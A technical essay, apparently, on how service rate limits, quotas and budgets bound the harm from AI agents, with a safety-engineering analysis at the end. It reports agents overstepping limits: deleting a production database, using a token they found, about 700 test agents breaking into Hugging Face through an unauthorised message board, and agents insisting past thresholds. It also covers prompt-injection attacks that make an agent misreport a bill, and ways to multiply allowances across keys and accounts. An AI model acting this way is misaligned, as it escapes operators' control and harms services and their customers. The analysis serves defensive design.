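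A shared counter can also restrain agents that are each too slow to reach the limit alone. Twenty agents that each write 12 emails a minute try to send 240 in total, and after the initial burst the counter lets through only a quarter of those.

Separate keys can also make the instances take longer to stop. Revoking one shared key stops all 20 instances, but with 20 keys someone has to revoke each one. If that person starts after 35 minutes and revokes one a minute, the last instance runs for 54 minutes and the ceiling rises from 43,200 to 54,600.

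### What each service adds together

GitHub, where many coding agents work, applies rate limits at several scopes, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. Requests without a login count against the IP address they come from, at 60 an hour. Once a user logs in, all of that user's access tokens and all the apps acting on the user's behalf normally share 5,000 requests an hour, so a second token gives an agent no extra capacity.

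Other kinds of credential have their own allowances. An app that an organisation installs can act as itself, with at least 5,000 requests an hour. The token that GitHub issues to automated jobs allows 1,000 an hour for each repository (the folder that holds a project). Someone with ten repositories could therefore have agents making at least 20,000 requests an hour, with 5,000 from their personal allowance, 5,000 from the app and 10,000 from the repositories.

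GitHub generally allows 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour. Content created on the website counts toward the same limits, so an agent doesn't get a fresh allowance by switching from the API to the website.

The workplace chat service Slack divides its limits more finely, counting calls separately for each app, method (one kind of request, such as listing channels) and workspace, according to its *Rate limits*. An app that exceeds a limit must wait before calling that method again with any of its tokens for that workspace, but it can still call other methods there or the same method in other workspaces. For posting, Slack generally allows one message a second per channel and also limits messages across the whole workspace. An agent sending a wrong announcement to 30 channels could post about 30 copies in the first second if the workspace limit allows it.

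Anthropic sets its API limits for a whole organisation, so adding keys doesn't raise them. Most models have separate limits, however. On the Start tier, an organisation can send 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5 and another 4,000 to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The ten request limits Anthropic lists for that tier add up to 25,000 a minute. The monthly spending cap covers all models together, so an organisation can't avoid it by switching between them.

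Documentation can leave the scope of a limit unclear. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, says in *Rate limits and quotas* that the entry-level limits apply to each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation, but Anthropic says it sets them for the whole organisation. A customer with ten workspaces would have ten allowances by AWS's description and one by Anthropic's. AWS's page may be out of date, because it calls the entry level "Tier 1" where Anthropic calls it "Start". An operator whose safety calculation depends on the answer should ask or run a test.

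The scope can differ between limits even within one product. At GitLab, another site for hosting code, whoever writes each limit chooses its scope. GitLab's *Rate Limiting*, a page in its staff handbook, says that the scope is commonly a user, a project or both. One limit in GitLab's *Non-configurable rate limits* counts per user for people who have logged in and per IP address for everyone else. Counting by project has an advantage when several agents work on the same project, because all users who change it share its counter, whichever keys they hold.

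### When one token can act for many users

Glean, which sells search and AI agents for companies' internal information, limits each user's token to 30 requests a second. It also has global tokens, which let a program act on behalf of a user it names. According to Glean's *Rate Limits*, these requests count against the named user's quota, not the token creator's.

That rule makes sense for an application that serves a whole company, because each employee's searches count only against that employee. But an agent with a global token gets a separate allowance for each user it may name. A user can start one agent run every two seconds. If the same rule applies to that limit, a token that can act for 200 users could start 100 runs a second. A single machine could not exceed that rate, because Glean limits each IP address to 100 requests a second.

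Glean's documentation suggests distributing requests across users' quotas when an application needs to make many of them. An agent built this way could use up employees' allowances, and they might notice when their searches are refused. An alert based on each user's total might not trigger, because every total could look normal.

Pumble, another workplace chat service, sets a tighter overall cap on top of its per-user limits. Pumble's *Rate limits* allows an app 1,000 requests a minute for each user it acts for, but no more than 3,000 in total. Three users at full speed reach that cap, so adding a fourth would not let the app make more requests. Glean's overall cap of 8,000 requests a minute covers all API traffic for the customer's installation. A runaway application that reached it would also block the company's other applications, whereas under Pumble's cap it would block only itself.

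The services count quite different things. (The AI company Mistral, in Mistral's *Usage limits*, adds one more scope by setting its rate limits per workspace.)

| Service | Requests it adds together | What can bring a fresh allowance |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Everything sent by or for one user | An app acting as itself, or automated jobs in another repository |
| Slack | One app's calls to one method in one workspace | Another method or workspace |
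| Anthropic | An organisation's calls to one model or group of models | Another model, within the same spending cap |
| Glean | Calls made for one user | Another user, up to the caps per address and per installation |
| Pumble | Calls an app makes for one user | Another user, up to the app's cap |
| Mistral | Calls from one workspace | Another workspace |

### What a shared counter costs

A single counter limits the total number of requests, but the agents that share it compete for them. If one of 20 agents runs a script that uses up each minute's allowance in the first second, the other 19 get little besides 429 errors. One of them may be trying to restore the contacts that the script is deleting. Revoking the shared key stops the deletions, but it also stops the repair until someone issues another key. An operator can avoid this by reserving a separate key and counter for repair work and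 making sure the other agents can't use them. The second counter raises the 35-minute ceiling in the earlier example by 2,160 requests, which seems acceptable.

On GitHub, the requests an app makes on a user's behalf can use up the limit on that user's personal tokens. Some apps that large organisations own or approve can make 15,000 requests an hour for a user, while personal tokens are limited to 5,000. In GitHub's example, such an app makes 10,000 requests. The user's personal tokens then stop working, but the app can still make 5,000 more requests.

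A penalty triggered by one agent can also stop every other agent that uses the same app. GitHub warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests after a refusal, and Slack may permanently disable an app that keeps posting over its limit. Such a ban would at least end a runaway loop, as the virus throttle's block did.

A shared counter also makes it hard to tell who used the allowance. In *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit*, a post on Zuplo's blog, nate (2026) describes connecting Claude to GitHub and hitting "a 5,000-request-per-hour ceiling" about two minutes into a conversation. Using the full allowance in that time would take more than 40 requests a second, which is very fast for an agent reading issues and listing files. Other programs may already have used most of the hour's allowance, or Claude may have hit one of GitHub's short-term limits, which can return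 the same error code. The post also cites a complaint about Sentry, an error-monitoring service that allows each user 60 requests a minute. Three or four automated runs on one user's account reportedly used that up within seconds.

### Twenty agents and a browser

A software developer traced one of these shared counters in October 2026 and found that he had wrongly blamed his agents for his rate limit. Cockayne (2026), in *I blamed the agents for my rate limit*, describes running more than twenty agent sessions on GitLab.com, all using his personal token. They pushed code, commented on issues and opened merge requests, which are proposed changes for review.

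GitLab had introduced new limits on its free plan on 19 October. When Cockayne started getting 429 errors, he assumed the agents were causing them. He began moving them to service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people.

The next morning, he got another 429 although the agents had been idle all night. He asked the coordinating session to investigate. Every ten seconds, it read the header in which GitLab reports how many requests it has counted in the current window. It also watched the network connections of the agents' server, while a session on his Mac logged which local programs were contacting GitLab.

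The agents' server had sent only the sampling requests, which used about 6% of the allowance. The machines that run his automated tests contacted GitLab constantly, but with their own tokens, and his counter didn't move. At about 9:45, it rose by 69 requests between two consecutive readings. Eight minutes later, a second burst pushed the count to 130, past a limit of 100 a minute, and GitLab refused his requests.

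Cockayne had been opening merge requests in his browser. Each page sends separate requests for its parts, perhaps 25 to 35 by the coordinating agent's estimate. Opening four pages in quick succession could use the whole minute's allowance.

The trace rules out the agents as the cause that morning, but not the previous afternoon, when they had been working. It is one person's account, and the number of requests per page is a guess. Still, it shows a problem with agents sharing a counter with the person who supervises them. GitLab refused Cockayne's requests while he was reviewing the agents' changes. If this happened while an agent was making a mistake, the limit could keep the reviewer from seeing the mistake and so lengthen the time it takes to stop the agent.

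He still thinks service accounts were the right decision, mainly because when twenty sessions shared one identity, he couldn't easily tell which had done what. Service accounts may also raise the total number of requests allowed. GitLab Dedicated, a different version of the product, applies limits to each user or service account, according to GitLab's *Authenticated user rate limits*. If GitLab.com counts the same way, five service accounts limited to 100 requests a minute each could make 500 between them.

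### Scheduling agents on one key

An operator can keep a single counter for all the agents and make them take turns. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler that does this, *HIVEMIND*, after an incident on 15 April 2026. They had started 11 Claude Code agents at once, all using one Anthropic key and one network proxy (a program that relays traffic). Three agents failed partway through, after using about 45,000 tokens each.

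Agyemang and colleagues blame a lack of coordination and say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they don't report testing this. Two agents failed when their connections dropped, and the third failed after a 502, an error that an intermediate server returns when it gets no valid response. None of these is a 429, the error for exceeding a rate limit, so the rate limit may not have been the cause.

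HiveMind is itself a proxy, which sits between the agents and the company that provides the model. It borrows five methods from operating systems and networks:

- It caps the number of requests in progress, at five by default for Anthropic.
- It tracks the rate limit and pauses the agents when little of the allowance remains.
- It halves the number of simultaneous requests after an error or when replies are slow, then raises it gradually. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it refuses everything for ten seconds and then tries a single request.
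- It gives each agent a budget of tokens, and when the budget runs out, it saves the agent's state and stops it.
- It puts tasks in a queue by priority, and holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one.

It also retries failed requests itself, so the agents see a delay instead of an error.

The main tests of HiveMind used simulated agents and a simulated API. With five agents, none failed, whether or not HiveMind was used. In the six scenarios with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 0% to 18% with it.

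These figures probably overstate the improvement over an ordinary harness. In four of the six larger scenarios, every agent died without HiveMind even though Agyemang and colleagues added no random errors, so refusals by the simulated API must have been enough to kill them. Many real clients wait and retry after a refusal. Retrying also made the biggest difference when the researchers switched off parts of HiveMind. Without retries, 7 of 11 agents died, and with only the cap on simultaneous requests left on, 9 died. At most one died when they removed any other part they tested.

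The results also vary between runs. In a simulated replay of the April incident, HiveMind lost 18% of the agents in the main test, but none when the researchers reran the scenario to compare HiveMind's parts. They also tested it with real models, but on local servers that queue requests themselves, and every agent finished with or without HiveMind. Those tests show that HiveMind adds less than three milliseconds per request, but can't show that it prevents failures on a commercial API.

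Scheduling doesn't change the ceiling of b + rT, but it helps the agents use more of it. If all 11 agents are emailing the wrong customers, a scheduler that keeps them running also keeps the emails going out. But it also gives an operator one place to stop every agent, and its priorities could let a repair task go first. HiveMind manages calls to the model and doesn't coordinate what the agents do with their tools, so the email service, or something in front of it, would still have to count the emails.

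### Moving to the next account

When an account reaches its usage limit, a harness can send the same request through the next account at the same provider or switch to a backup model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists this choice among 30 decisions that a harness designer has to make. Joshi notes that the first option keeps the same model but needs several accounts. One test he suggests uses two accounts, the first already at its limit, and checks that the second serves the request.

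The harness treats this as ordinary error handling, so it can happen without any model deciding to get around a limit. The user may not notice it. Joshi's rules require a label on any reply from a model the user didn't choose, but not on a reply from the same model through a different account.

His catalogue comes mainly from building his own desktop harness, Crewroom, and manually testing ten others. It shows that this design exists, but not how common it is.

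Using several keys weakens even a cap that never resets. If each key stops working permanently after 500 requests, a harness with three keys can make 1,500. If the agent can create keys, the total has no maximum. An operator who relies on a cap per key therefore has to control who can create keys and which ones the agent can find. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, so an agent may be able to reach more keys than its operator intended.

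Counting inside the harness can avoid some of this. A main agent can start helper agents to do part of its work, and Joshi's rules charge the helpers' costs to the main agent and stop them when it stops. If a harness also counted the helpers' actions toward the main agent, it would have one total for the whole group, whichever keys they used.

Using several allowances is often proper. GitHub suggests that organisations replace a personal token with an app if they want a higher limit, and Glean recommends spreading requests over users. Anthropic accepts requests for higher limits and lets an organisation divide its allowance among workspaces, by hand or through the *Rate Limits API*. In all these cases the service knows who the customer is and has agreed to the arrangement.

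Evasion means obtaining allowances that the service would have refused if it had known who was asking. Moving between two paid accounts may or may not be evasion, depending on the provider's terms and on whether the customer opened both honestly. Twenty permitted counters let through as many requests as 20 fraudulent ones. But an operator can list the permitted counters and remove some, whereas the service has to discover the fraudulent ones.

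### Thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest documented case of this kind. It accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

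That averages about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier can now send more requests than that in one minute. The average doesn't show how use varied between accounts, but it suggests that a per-account limit would have had to be extremely low to prevent the copying.

The laboratories used so many accounts to get indirect access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer commercially in China, as well as to avoid rate limits. They used services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says DeepSeek's traffic pattern suggested an attempt to increase throughput, among other aims. If each account could make 60 requests a minute with a burst capacity of 60, 20,000 accounts could make 43.2 million requests in 35 minutes.

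Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, timing and kinds of prompt. In effect, it had to work out afterwards which accounts to count together. These are Anthropic's own findings about competitors, and the post, which also argues for export controls on chips, includes no independent confirmation of the numbers.

Many agents can also end up on one target without anyone assigning them to it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.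 About 700 took part in the attack.

An operator who starts agents on separate tasks might reasonably calculate a ceiling for each one. But if 700 agents use the same service, and each has its own counter capped at 60 requests a minute, the service could receive 1,512,000 requests in 35 minutes, compared with 2,160 from a single agent.

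## Which kinds of limit come closer to bounding harm?

A plain request limit sets only b and r in the harm bound, h × (b + r × t). A service or an operator can tighten the bound by changing what the limit counts or by not letting it reset.

### Separate limits for dangerous operations

The simplest change is to give a dangerous operation its own, smaller b and r. Suppose a contact service allows 60 requests a minute with a burst of 60, but deletions also draw on a second bucket that holds six tokens and refills at six an hour. In 35 minutes an agent can still make 2,160 requests, but at most nine can be deletions. Ordinary work can continue at the same speed. The harm per deletion, h, stays the same, so this doesn't help if one deletion can remove everything.

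EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has separate buckets of this kind for launching and terminating machines. In a 2024 copy of AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, each bucket has a capacity of 1,000, but the launch bucket refills at 2 a second and the termination bucket at 20. Starting with both buckets full, an agent could terminate 5,000 machines in 200 seconds but would need more than half an hour to launch 5,000 replacements.

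The destructive operation therefore has the looser limit. This probably suits AWS, since a launch takes up capacity and a termination frees it. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, also restricts creation. Once a shop has 500,000 product variants, such as sizes and colours, it can add only 10,000 a day on most plans. dbt likewise limits creating users but not deleting them. An operator who wants a strict limit on deletions will often have to set it in a gateway, a program that checks the agent's requests on their way to the service.

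### Counting recipients, records and money

AWS counts machines instead of requests in EC2's buckets, so an agent can't get more machines by asking for more in each call. A customer can use up a full bucket with one request for 1,000 machines or four requests for 250 each.

If the email service in the earlier example allowed 60 recipients a minute instead of 60 requests, the agent could reach 2,160 people in 35 minutes rather than 216,000, no matter how it grouped them into requests. The h in the bound would then be the harm from one wrong email rather than from a hundred.

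A cap on batch size also lowers h, but doesn't change the counter. Shopify accepts at most 250 items in any list in a request, so an agent that sends a list of products to change can get at most 250 wrong per list, though it can send another list immediately afterwards.

Quantity limits work best for money, because the harm of a wrong payment is roughly its amount. If an agent can pay out $1,000 per calendar day and someone checks on it every 24 hours, it can lose at most $2,000 between checks, since 24 hours can touch two calendar days. A limit of 200 payments a day doesn't cap the amount lost. Quantity limits work less well for records, because some records matter much more than others. Deleting the records of 50 customers who left years ago is a nuisance, but deleting those of the 50 largest customers could ruin a small company.

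The service also needs to know the quantity before it acts, and a request to delete everything that matches a query doesn't state it. Services already solve a similar problem for reading data. Shopify estimates the most a query could use, deducts that amount from the client's allowance, and returns the unused part when the query finishes. A service could likewise count the records that match a deletion request and deduct that number from the client's allowance before deleting them.

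### Charging more for heavier calls

Shopify's estimates are in points because its main API runs on GraphQL, a query language in which a client can ask for thousands of related items in one request. The number of requests is a poor measure of the work they cause, so Shopify gives each request a weight.

Weights could bound harm very well. If each call's weight in points were at least as large as the harm it could do, total harm could never exceed b + r × t, with b and r in points. The operator wouldn't need a separate figure for the worst call, and a call that weighed more than the bucket could hold would never run.

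The points in use today measure server work rather than harm, as an older version of GitHub's *Resource limitations* explains of its own points. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* gives the example of a query that lists 100 repositories, 50 issues in each and 60 labels on each issue. GitHub counts this as 5,101 internal requests, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 51 points. By the same formula, a request that deletes one thing and fetches no lists would use the minimum, 1 point.

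GitHub has a second points system for its per-minute limits, in which a GraphQL request costs 5 points if it changes something and 1 if it doesn't. The cap of 2,000 points a minute leaves room for 400 changes. In GitHub's older REST API, most requests that create, edit or delete something also cost 5 points, so posting a comment usually costs as much as deleting a file. (GitHub doesn't publish the cost of some operations.)

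By default, Shopify's rate limits count a change as 10 points and reading an object as 1. Shopify's engineers say changes count for more because they put more load on servers, since a change can update databases and search indexes and send notifications. They judged the system by whether points rose in proportion to the time queries took to run. Shopify also exempts bulk operations, its method for fetching large amounts of data, from these limits. An agent with permission to read customer records could use a bulk operation to copy all of them without the point limits slowing it down.

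Requests that put a heavy load on a service are sometimes also risky. A 2024 copy of AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* gives the lowest limit to three operations because they take the most time and resources. Two of them change which network traffic may reach a machine, which is among the riskier things an agent could do. But even under a low limit, one such request may be enough to expose a machine to the whole internet. Load-based point systems generally assign more points to changes than to most small reads, which fits the greater risk of changes, but an operator can't use the points to work out how much damage an agent could do.

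Some researchers have proposed weighting calls by their consequences. *CASEL* (2026) scores each call by multiplying the probability that it is wrong by how bad the result would be, and can add up the scores in a ledger. The total is an expected loss, so limiting it does not cap the actual loss. If an agent has a 1% chance of being wrong about deleting a database worth $100,000, the call would add $1,000 to the ledger, but the company would lose $100,000 if the agent were wrong.

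Someone also has to choose the weights. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) penalises low-, medium- and high-risk tools by 0, 1 and 4. These penalties are meant to favour a safer route to the same goal, so their exact values matter little as long as their order and spacing are right. A harm budget would need accurate values, because it matters greatly whether a high-risk call is four times or four thousand times as bad as a medium one. The paper also acknowledges that its weights miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together, as when one call turns off a database's deletion protection and the next deletes the database.

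*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes deducting from a budget, for each action, the loss that would remain after everything reversible had been reversed. A deletion that the customer can undo for 48 hours would then use less of the budget than a permanent one. Mohammadi calls setting these deductions the central open problem, because actions differ, their losses can be linked, and an attacker may understate them.

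### Totals that end with the task

Even with well-chosen weights, a bucket of points keeps refilling. AppDirect, which runs software marketplaces, uses one that refills at 100 points a second, or 8.64 million a day.

If a limit sets a total for the whole task and doesn't reset, the bound no longer depends on t. An agent that may send N messages for a task can do at most h × N harm. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes such a budget, but it counts estimated safety costs instead of messages. The system rejects any step that would exceed the budget and has the agent choose another action. If a step would exactly use up the budget, the system allows it and then stops the workflow.

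Agents can exceed a limit on total use if the software checks it too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent, includes a test of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers. LiteLLM counts the cost of a call only after the call returns, so spending exceeded the cap by the cost of the call that crossed it. With 20 agents sharing the budget, the excess could be as much as the cost of 20 calls. *Agent libOS* (2026) avoids this by reserving the most a call could use before sending it, then releasing what is left over. If it can't determine whether the call ran, it normally counts the maximum as used.

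A task total is also easy to get round by splitting the work. An agent capped at 500 emails per task can reach 2,000 customers in four tasks. *Agent libOS*, like Joshi's harness, counts what helpers use against the process that started them, but it doesn't add together separate tasks from separate employees.

Mohammadi's budget would catch them, because it belongs to the person or organisation the agents work for and covers all their agents. In a controlled study, checks on individual actions let a group of agents exceed the owner's risk limit by up to 48 times, while the shared budget kept every correctly charged run within it. That result depends on correct charging, and Mohammadi thinks the pricing is hard. A company-wide total that never resets will also stop every agent eventually. Someone then has to raise it, and if software raises it automatically each month, the total has become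 a quota.

### Limits taken from the user's request

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines several of these limits and tested it on agents under attack. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, was mainly defending against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Before a task begins, a language model turns the user's request into rules. A value constraint might allow emails only to one address, a per-action limit might allow at most $200 per transfer, and a total limit might allow at most three emails per task. The system adds a list of tools that agents used for similar past tasks. It also sets "behavioural thresholds" on tool calls, on calls that change data or contact an outside party, and on tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without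 attacks, or the highest value seen if there are fewer than 20 runs.

Ordinary software then checks every call, with no further judgement by a model. It blocks any call that breaks a rule from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would cross a behavioural threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reread the user's request, and raises that threshold by half. The agent may then propose the same call again.

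An agent can therefore get past the thresholds by insisting. A threshold that starts at 10 deletions rises to 15, 22.5 and then about 34. After 14 interventions, it is above 2,900, so an agent that wrongly insists each time can delete all 2,000 of a firm's customers. A mistaken agent may well insist, because it believes the deletions are part of the task.

The totals from the user's request set a real ceiling only if the user gives a number. Du and colleagues tell the model not to add restrictions that the request doesn't state, so a request like "Email the affected customers about their refund" would set no total. If the model twice fails to produce usable rules, the task goes ahead without any rules from the request.

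### How much the counting helped

On DTap, a set of tests covering 14 fields of work, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents under attack also completed slightly more of their users' tasks, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the three other sets of tests, 46.8% to 62.5% of attacks succeeded without RATION, and at most 1.4% succeeded with it.

Much of this improvement comes from rules that don't count anything. Du and colleagues switched the parts on one after another, using DTap's telecom tasks and AgentDyn, a set of open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks:

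| Controls switched on | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecom | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Value constraints and per-action limits | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus totals from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the totals and thresholds together account for 17.8 of the 52.3 percentage points. On the telecom tasks, they account for 2.5 of the 35.9 points, all from the totals. These shares depend on the order of the rules, because a threshold's share excludes attacks that an earlier rule stopped.

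The two columns also come from different models. Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap but the older GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn, because no AgentDyn attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.4. The strong evidence for counting therefore comes from a model that was more vulnerable to these attacks. The tests also record whether an attacker reached a goal, not how many records or dollars the victim lost, so they show that limits on totals can stop some attacks but not how tightly those limits bound harm.

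RATION performed worst in DTap's medical tasks, where attack success fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%. Those tasks involve diagnoses, treatment plans and billing codes. An attacker may succeed there by changing the agent's answer, which needs no extra calls.

The attacks that Du and colleagues designed against RATION itself show the same thing more clearly. They gave two automated attackers a description of the defence and up to 200 attempts per task. Attack success on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one attacker and 15.7% with the other. All the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes an attacker can't change. In one, the altered description included a false billing rule to round up. The agent looked up the right customer, received a bill of $75.89 and reported $80.00. It made a normal number of calls, and each call looked normal.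 When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both attackers' success rates fell to 1.2%.

Du and colleagues also reran the Cornell study's scenario in which a server answers an ordinary request with a 429. Without a defence, 11.1% of runs contained unsafe behaviour, and with RATION none did. But there were only 18 tasks, so the difference is two runs. The undefended rate is also far below the Cornell study's 91.7%, partly because Du and colleagues counted only unsafe actions that succeeded. A companion scenario, in which the requested page doesn't exist, gives better evidence, because unsafe runs fell from ten of 12 to none. The researchers credit cumulative counting, saying that agents that keep searching build up far more activity than usual. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the thresholds separately here, and the list of allowed tools may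 have contributed to the drop.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the system covers a small set of quantities and can enforce rules only on what a tool's interface exposes. A tool that accepts any typed command exposes little, and `terraform destroy` would presumably count as one call. Particular uses may need their own quantities, or rules about how several tools combine, which a domain expert has to identify and check. Setting the thresholds also requires representative past runs. When the researchers replaced real requests with invented ones, security hardly changed, but on one set of tests, agents that weren't under attack completed only 48% of their tasks, down from 80%.

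### What tight limits cost

A threshold at the 95th percentile interrupts some legitimate work by design. About one in 20 past runs exceeded each threshold, and with three thresholds, up to three in 20 exceeded at least one. RATION only prompts the agent to reconsider, so most of that work can continue. If the thresholds were hard ceilings, the same runs would fail. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3% with the thresholds on, but on the telecom tasks the share rose from 70.0% to 72.7%. Both changes are smaller than the margins of error, which are 7 to 12 points.

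*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) measured the effect of a hard cap more directly. It limited an agent to between 10 and 50 tool calls per question as the agent searched a large collection of linked data for answers. With 10 calls, the agent ran out on 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set, and 63.6% of its answers were right. With 30 calls, it ran out on 11 questions, and a higher cap brought no measurable gain. The agent used about 13 turns on average, so the cap had to be more than twice the average before it stopped measurably hurting results. At that level, an agent could go wrong on an ordinary task for many calls before the cap stopped it.

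These agents only read data, and the worst result was a poor answer. An agent that uses up its total while changing records can leave the work half done, as with the bookings that ended up in neither calendar. In bulk work, a total large enough for the right 2,000 emails also allows 2,000 wrong ones. A value constraint, such as a list of the customers who are owed money, limits this harm more than any count does.

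### Who can set each limit

The service and the operator have different information. The service can count the records a deletion would remove and identify which requests come from the same customer. It usually can't determine where one task ends and the next begins, or which records the customer would miss most.

| Change | What it does to the harm bound | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for an operation | Lowers b and r for that operation | The service, or a gateway that can tell operations apart |
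| Limit on a quantity | Replaces harm per request with harm per recipient, record or dollar | The service, or a gateway if the request states the quantity |
| Weights | Replaces h with points, if the points match the harm | The service for load, the operator for consequence |
| Total per task | Replaces b + r × t with a fixed number | The operator, or the service if it can cap a key for life and each task has its own |

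Operators can set these limits themselves by putting a gateway between the agent and the service. The gateway can allow one agent three deletions without restricting the company's other programs, which few services will do on request. But it can count only the requests that pass through it. If the agent finds a key, as the PocketOS agent found its token, and can reach the service directly, its deletions will go through uncounted.

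## Can a limit enforced by an outside service count as an independent protection layer?

Engineers at chemical plants decide how far to rely on each relief valve, alarm and automatic shut-off. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which counts a safeguard only if it could stop a particular accident by itself. An operator of an AI agent can judge a service's rate limit the same way.

According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), companies often argued about how many protection layers a process needed, and sometimes the loudest or most persistent person won. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) grew out of these arguments and offers a rough calculation instead, often accurate only to the nearest factor of ten.

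### How the calculation works

An analyst starts with one accident and one initiating event, the fault that sets it off. The analyst estimates how often the fault occurs and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer doesn't work when needed:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank sticks once every ten years while the tank is filling. An alarm with its own gauge, together with the operator who responds to it, fails one time in ten. A separate automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same gauge that sticks, it fails whenever the gauge does. The analyst then has to leave the alarm out of the calculation, which gives one overflow in 1,000 years.

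A safeguard has to meet several criteria before its PFD can enter the formula. Three of them come from the UK Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The other is among seven attributes that CCPS has proposed, as listed in Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* (IPL stands for independent protection layer):

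- The layer is effective, which means that it prevents this accident when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer in the calculation.
- It is dependable enough to justify the PFD the analyst gives it.
- It is auditable, so that someone can check and test that it still works.

By custom, a layer should also make the accident at least ten times rarer, which requires a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or less. A table in the CCPS handbook gives screening figures of 0.1 for a plant's basic control system and 0.01 for a relief valve. It gives the range of published values for relief valves as 0.1 to 0.00001.

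Analysts often get the criteria wrong. British regulators reviewed a sample of assessments after Buncefield and found "some fundamental errors" in how companies had calculated and assigned independent layers, according to a notice on the website of UKOPA, a pipeline operators' association.

### One deletion

Suppose an agent tries to delete the production database once every two years, and the database provider allows 60 requests a minute. The limit doesn't block the deletion, so the limit's PFD is 1. The company loses the database 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 times a year, the same as it would without the limit. The PocketOS agent needed only one call to delete its database, so a request limit would have earned no credit under LOPA.

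A permission check would count as an independent protection layer. If it fails one time in 100, perhaps because someone has issued the wrong key, the company loses the database 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years.

Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify as an independent protection layer in one scenario and not in another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the same point about different failures of the same equipment. A rate limit that works well against one accident may therefore not count against another, and an operator can't give it a single probability of failure on demand (PFD) for everything the agent might do.

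### 10,000 wrong messages

Suppose the accident is an agent sending 10,000 wrong messages, one per request. At 50 requests a second, it would finish in 200 seconds. A limit of 60 requests a minute with a token bucket of 60 lets the first 60 through at once and the other 9,940 at one a second, so the agent needs about 166 minutes.

The limit still lets all 10,000 messages through. Under the fuel storage standards, a complete layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. If any of these is missing, the safeguard counts only as an enhancement to another layer. The standards give the example of a high-level alarm that has a separate sensor but no planned response when it sounds. A rate limit, by contrast, acts on every request over the allowance, but it doesn't detect that the messages are wrong, and it accepts the next one when a token arrives.

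The layer that can prevent this accident consists of the limit, an alarm, a person who responds and a way to cut the agent off. It works only if everything from the first wrong message to the cut-off takes less than 166 minutes. The figures here are assumptions:

| What can go wrong | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The limit isn't working, or is looser than the operator thinks | 2% |
| No alarm goes off | 2% |
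| Nobody recognises the problem and acts within 166 minutes | 5% |
| Revoking the key doesn't stop the messages | 1% |

All four parts have to work, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 90.3%. The chain's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore about 0.097, which just meets the minimum tenfold risk reduction. If the agent makes this mistake twice a year, all 10,000 messages go out about 0.19 times a year, or about once every five years.

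The limit and the alarm with its response count as one layer, because neither works without the other. The limit gives the person 166 minutes to respond instead of 200 seconds, but the extra time doesn't help if no alarm alerts them to the problem. An analyst who counted two layers, each with a PFD of 0.1, would get 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years, which is about ten times too optimistic.

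The time available also depends on what the operator considers an accident. If 1,000 wrong messages would already be a disaster, the agent reaches that number in 15 minutes and 40 seconds, and 5% looks far too low for the chance of a late response. The first few hundred messages go out in either case.

### The rules for alarms

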